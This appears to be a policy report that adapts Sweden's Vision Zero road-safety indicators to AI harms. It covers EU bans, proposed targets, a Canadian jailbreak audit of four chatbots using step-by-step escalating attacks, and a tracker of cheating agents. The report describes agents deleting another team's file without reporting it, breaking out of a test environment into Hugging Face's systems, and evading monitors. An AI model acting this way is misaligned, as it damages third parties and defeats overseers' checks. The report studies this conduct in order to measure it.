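| Condition | Around 2020 | Later value | Level to reach by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic within the speed limit, state roads | 49% | 54% (2024) | 80% |
| Traffic with a barrier between directions, state roads at 90–120 km/h | 85% | 85% (2024) | 96% |
| Car occupants wearing a seat belt | 97.9% | 95.7% (2021) | 99.5% |
| Traffic with a sober driver | 99.75% of drivers tested (2019) | No figure (2022) | 99.9% |
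| City streets with a limit of 30 or 40 km/h, not 50 | 65% | 69% (2022) | 99% |
| Cyclists wearing a helmet | 47% | 47% (2024) | 80% |

The values for 2024 come from Trafikverket, and the sobriety figure comes from ITF's *Road Safety Report 2021* (2021). Analysts set the 2030 levels by describing a road system with almost no deaths in 2050 and working out what Sweden would need by 2030 to be on track for it and to meet its interim limit of 133 deaths.

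An indicator must have an established relationship with deaths or serious injuries. It must also be easy to measure in the same way every year, which Hurtig and colleagues consider more important than representing the whole country perfectly.

Indicators can reveal a problem before it kills anyone. In 2021 and 2022 the agency did not adapt any speed limits to the safety of the roads. It dropped plans to lower the limit to 80 km/h on about 2,000 km of road, and an appeal raised the limit to 90 km/h on another 300 km. Anyone following the indicators could see that the work had stalled and who was responsible.

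An indicator can also disappear if it depends on another body's routine work and that work stops. The sobriety figure came from checkpoints, which the police suspended in March 2020 to avoid spreading Covid-19. Two years later Sweden still had no usable figure, although a quarter of road deaths involved alcohol or drugs.

A good indicator also does not make anyone act on it. At a meeting of Sweden's coordinating group for Vision Zero, officials heard that deaths were too high to be on track for the 2030 target and that the pace of work needed to meet the indicators would be hard to achieve in practice (Mörk, 2026, *GNS möte nr 2 2026*, minutes).

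### How researchers linked the indicators to deaths

The link is best established for speed. The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson compared crashes before and after changes in speed limits and found that deaths vary roughly with the fourth power of average speed. Trafikverket expects 80% compliance to lower average speed by about 5%. By Nilsson's rule, deaths would then fall by about 19%, since 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

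For barriers, researchers compare a road before and after the work with a similar road that nobody rebuilt. Car technology is harder, because people who choose a car with automatic braking may be more careful drivers anyway. Rizzi and Strandroth, in *Road Safety Analysis*, describe a way round this that uses only crash records. Researchers pick one type of crash that the technology could prevent, such as hitting the car in front, and one that it couldn't, such as being hit from behind. The estimated reduction is

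1 − (A₁ / B₁) / (A₀ / B₀)

where *A* counts the preventable crashes, *B* counts the others, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for cars with and without the technology. If cars with automatic braking have 300 crashes of type *A* and 500 of type *B*, and cars without it have 1,000 of each, the reduction is 1 − 0.6 / 1 = 40%. This is the figure that the insurer Folksam gave the coordinating group for real cars. The method could be useful for AI, since few companies publish how much people use their products, but somebody would still have to record the harm.

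Adding up the effects of several measures can count the same life twice. In 2008 the Swedish Road Administration made a crude correction for this by adding up the lives each measure would save and multiplying the total by 0.6. Analysts have since examined deaths one by one instead. In one of Rizzi and Strandroth's examples, a driver dies in 2018 when a 2007 car without electronic stability control leaves the road. The technology became standard in 2012, five years after the car was built, so the analysts assume that by 2023 a driver in the same situation would have it and survive. A roadside barrier due by 2030 would also have prevented the death, but they remove the death from the forecast only once.

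Seat belt use shows how an indicator can improve without saving many lives. Between 1997 and 2007, more Swedish drivers wore belts, but the share of killed drivers who were wearing one did not rise. The new belt wearers were apparently not the drivers having the worst crashes. According to ITF figures for 2020, only 2.4% of drivers went without a belt, but they made up 32% of the drivers killed, which implies that they were about 19 times as likely to die as other drivers. Wearing a belt only roughly halves the risk of death, so most of the difference must come from how, when and in what state these people drive.

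A chatbot company could make the same mistake by improving its answers for millions of satisfied users without making the few hundred thousand in danger any safer.

### What AI policy already refuses to tolerate

The EU has banned certain AI practices since February 2025. They include scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and reading employees' or pupils' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. The highest fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The bans are close to zero-tolerance rules, although regulators can decide how severely to punish a breach.

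Most of the bans apply to a practice whether or not anyone can prove that it hurt somebody. For example, an inspector can check whether a school uses emotion recognition. But the ban on manipulative AI applies only where the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so enforcing it runs into the problem of attribution, which the other bans mostly avoid.

The ban on sexual images of children comes closest to a universal zero-tolerance rule. Many countries treat AI-made images as they treat photographs, and in February 2025 the British government announced that it would also outlaw AI tools designed to produce them, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. But a strict ban can make measurement harder, because a tester who checks whether a model will make such an image may commit a crime if it does. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised organisations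 run these tests.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. They have not done so. Its suggestions include keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons and banning systems that can copy themselves without human control. The nuclear rule would be a zero-tolerance rule about how AI is used. The ban on self-copying concerns what a system is able to do, so taken literally it sets a risk limit of zero, and no test could show that a developer had met it.

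Companies' safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 requires safeguards before the release of any model that could increase existing risks of "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The safeguards have to reduce the risk sufficiently, but the framework gives no probability, so in effect it sets a risk limit above zero without a stated number.

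The EU's code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models, published in July 2025, asks companies to define levels of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, and leave a safety margin. A company that signs the code may release a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. This rule also limits risk, but each company sets its own limit.

| Policy | Closest meaning of "zero" |
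| --- | --- |
| EU prohibited practices | Zero-tolerance rule |
| Bans on AI-made child abuse images | Zero-tolerance rule |
| Red lines on uses | Zero-tolerance rule |
| Red lines on capabilities | Risk limit of zero |
| Company capability thresholds | Risk limit above zero, without a number |
| EU code of practice | Risk limit above zero, set by each company |

None of these is a zero-harm target, because each sets a limit with consequences for exceeding it but doesn't require anyone to keep reducing the harm that occurs within that limit. A company could comply with all of them and still have no goal for the number of users who come to serious harm.

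### Three candidate targets

No government or company seems to have published a target for AI modeled on Sweden's Vision Zero. The three targets below are original to this report, and their dates and limits are only illustrative.

| | Wrongful arrests | Biased hiring | Mass casualties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Police arrest someone because software matched the wrong face | A screening tool rejects applicants because of their sex or ethnic origin | AI contributes to an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people |
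| Exposure | Face searches by police | Applications screened | Hours in use of models above a capability threshold |
| Date | Halve the 2028–2030 total by 2033–2035; no date for zero | No tool with a gap above one percentage point by 2031; no date for zero | Safeguard requirements apply from each release |
| Responsible body | Police force, with the software's developer | Employer, with the tool's developer | Developer, with a regulator that can stop a release |
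| Data source | Compulsory entry in arrest records, checked against search logs | Yearly outside test, and pass rates by group | Outside tests of safeguards, and protected near-miss reports |
| Response to a failure | Published review within 60 days that names a change | Repair or withdraw the tool, and reassess rejected applicants | Restrict the affected use, warn other developers, and retest before restoring it |

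Officials can count wrongful arrests. The count would include anyone arrested partly because of a facial recognition match who turns out not to be the person in the picture, even if a witness made the same mistake. The target would use three-year totals because one year's numbers are too small to be reliable. A country that averaged ten such arrests a year would have five or fewer in about 7% of years by chance alone.

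A leading indicator would show progress sooner. The obvious candidate is the share of arrests after a face match for which officers had independent evidence before the arrest. If 2,000 people a year were arrested after a match, a rise in that share from 60% to 90% would be too large to be chance. Reviewers could check the link to wrongful arrests as Swedish analysts do with road deaths, by going through past cases and estimating how many the extra evidence would have prevented. If it would have prevented hardly any, the police would need a different indicator.

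A police force could also reach zero by never searching for a face. That might be a reasonable choice, but the force should publish what it gave up, including crimes it would probably have solved.

Among diffuse harms, biased hiring is a better starting point than emotional dependence because auditors can measure it by swapping the names on identical applications. An auditor would need around 33,000 applications for each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point gap in pass rates when about 30% of applicants pass, or fewer when comparing pairs that differ only in the name. No human manager would read that many, but software can process them in an afternoon. The auditor should also check pass rates among real applicants, because swapping names won't reveal whether a tool marks people down for career breaks, which more women than men take.

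A gap of one percentage point isn't an acceptable final result. If a million people apply for jobs and half are women, that gap means the tool wrongly rejects 5,000 women. Since nobody can tell which women they are, the employer would have to reassess everyone the tool had turned down since the last test that found no gap.

It's too early to set a zero target for emotional dependence on chatbots. Psychologists would first have to agree on when attachment becomes a serious injury, and then find out how common it is among people who don't use chatbots much. Until then, a government could pay for a yearly survey without setting a target.

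The number of mass-casualty events caused by AI should already be zero, and keeping it there would be little evidence of how large the risk is. A target for these events therefore has to focus mainly on the state of the safeguards. One possible indicator is how long a known method of bypassing them keeps working. If people discover 12 methods a year and the developer takes 72 hours to block each one, the model is exposed for 864 hours, or about 10% of the year. Blocking each one in 12 hours would cut this to less than 2%.

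The developer should aim to shorten those hours rather than to reach zero discoveries or near misses, because a zero target would discourage it from looking for problems. None of this would measure the probability of a catastrophe, so the regulator would still have to decide how much unmeasured risk to accept before a release.

### A Canadian audit of four chatbots

Two sets of measurements from 2026 are plausible leading indicators for AI. The first comes from *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), which tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. The audit covered six of the seven kinds of harm in Bill C-34, which the Canadian government introduced in June 2026 and which would place safety duties on consumer chatbots. The six included incitement to violence and encouraging children to harm themselves. The audit left out child sexual abuse material, the harm least tolerated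 by law, because of its legal status.

A language model played the user. It opened each conversation innocently and then pushed step by step towards a harmful answer, while another model scored the replies for how specific and convincing they were. There were ten kinds of request, in English and French, with three attempts at each. Where possible the team tested both the consumer app and the developer interface, through which other companies build products on the same model. The attacker got what it wanted in 145 of 420 conversations, or 35%, but the average hides enormous differences:

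| Product | Developer interface | Consumer app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | About 7% |
| Meta AI | Not available | 5% |

The figure for Claude's app is calculated from the total. With only 60 conversations for each system, the results for Claude and Meta AI are too close to tell apart, but chance can't explain the gap between them and Gemini. Steel and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from a design choice that companies can fix. This strongly supports using the audit as an indicator, because a regulator can fairly require companies to match what a competitor has already achieved.

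It is unclear whether the results predict harm. The attacker behaved like a determined user who knew something about getting round safeguards, and the team used new accounts with no history. These conditions are very different from those of someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot over several months. Testing persistent attempts is still relevant to some vulnerable users, since OpenAI says Adam Raine got round its safeguards, but the audit can't show how many people a lower score would protect.

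Checking the test scores against actual injuries would also be hard. Even if researchers knew the rate of serious harm among each product's users, a meaningless test would rank four products correctly about 4% of the time by chance, because there are only 24 possible orders. A convincing check would need many more products, or a record of how harm changed after each product's score changed.

A single score can also hide changes in opposite directions. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit*, the policy memo accompanying the technical study, reports that after one update to Gemini, some harms became easier to elicit and others harder, while the overall failure rate stayed about the same. A target would therefore need a separate figure for each kind of harm.

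### Gray Swan's tracker of cheating agents

The second set comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and security. In December 2026 it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

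The score is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score of 20 models, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest score, at 62.8%. Each variant of a scenario ran only five times, so small differences among the lowest scores mean little.

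The case for linking this measure to serious harm is stronger than it is for the chatbot audit. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. It also describes a case in which the cheating was itself the harm, when in July 2026 OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

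This shows that cheating can lead to damage, but not that a model scoring 4% will do half as much damage as one scoring 8%. The tracker is only days old, and nobody has yet compared its scores with what the same models do in real companies.

The rate also doesn't measure how much harm each act causes and, as with harmful chatbot answers, the total can rise while the rate falls. Britain's AI Security Institute, which separately measures cheating on cybersecurity tests, warns that the consequences could grow even at a constant rate, because more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect (The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

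Gray Swan also measures how often attackers get help with chemical weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 1.4% of attempts and Gemini 4 Neon's in 5.7%. If each attempt succeeded independently at these rates, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on Astra and about 12 on Neon. The lower rate gives the developer more time to notice the attacker, but it is still far from zero.

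Skill matters as well. In Gray Swan's competition in November 2026, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants got past any model's safeguards, but those who did succeeded an average of 133 times each. A small group accounts for the danger, as with Swedish drivers who don't wear seat belts, and an average over everyone describes that group poorly.

### Training to the measure

Any indicator that affects sales or permission to operate gives developers a reason to improve the score in the easiest way. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still write similar scenarios and train on those. That training may make the model cheat less everywhere, as the indicator is meant to encourage, or only in situations that resemble the test, in which case the score no longer shows how the model behaves elsewhere.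 The second result is more likely if the model can tell a test from real use.

Cheating is especially hard to train against. When developers penalise a model each time a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to stop or to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and the measured rate falls either way. Cheating can also make agents look more capable than they are. NIST, the American standards agency, has found agents solving test tasks with information they were not supposed to access.

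A company could game the chatbot audit more simply, by making its product refuse anything that mentions suicide, violence or hatred. Steel and colleagues did not measure excessive refusal because they expect competition to correct it, as users leave products that refuse too much. That is plausible while safety scores are voluntary, but once a low score brings a fine, every competitor has the same reason to refuse. A regulator should therefore also measure something that excessive refusal would worsen, such as how often the chatbot gives useful help to simulated users in distress.

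Sweden has a similar problem with its indicator for speed-limit compliance. The easiest way to increase compliance is to raise the limits. In 2021, 67% of city traffic kept to the limit on 50 km/h streets but only 49% on 40 km/h streets, so a city that lowers its limits may see compliance fall even as its drivers slow down. Trafikverket also tracks average speed, which helps show whether a change in compliance reflects a change in how fast people drive.

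Car makers have long designed cars to do well in the crash tests of Euro NCAP, a European safety programme. The tests remain useful because the programme keeps raising its requirements and researchers check its scores against deaths and injuries in real crashes. One Swedish study used hospital records to compare pedestrians hit by cars with better and worse pedestrian safety scores. Those hit by the better-scoring cars had a 42% lower risk of death or lasting injury in 30 km/h zones and a 25% lower risk in 50 km/h zones. The study found no difference in 70 km/h zones.

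Developers could make a comparable check possible by giving outside evaluators a random sample of real agent runs. The evaluators would count how often each model cheated and compare that with its score on the tracker, separately for short and long tasks and for agents with more and less access. A score that predicts behaviour in ten-minute coding jobs may be of little use for an agent that runs unattended for a week, just as those pedestrian ratings were of little use at 70 km/h.
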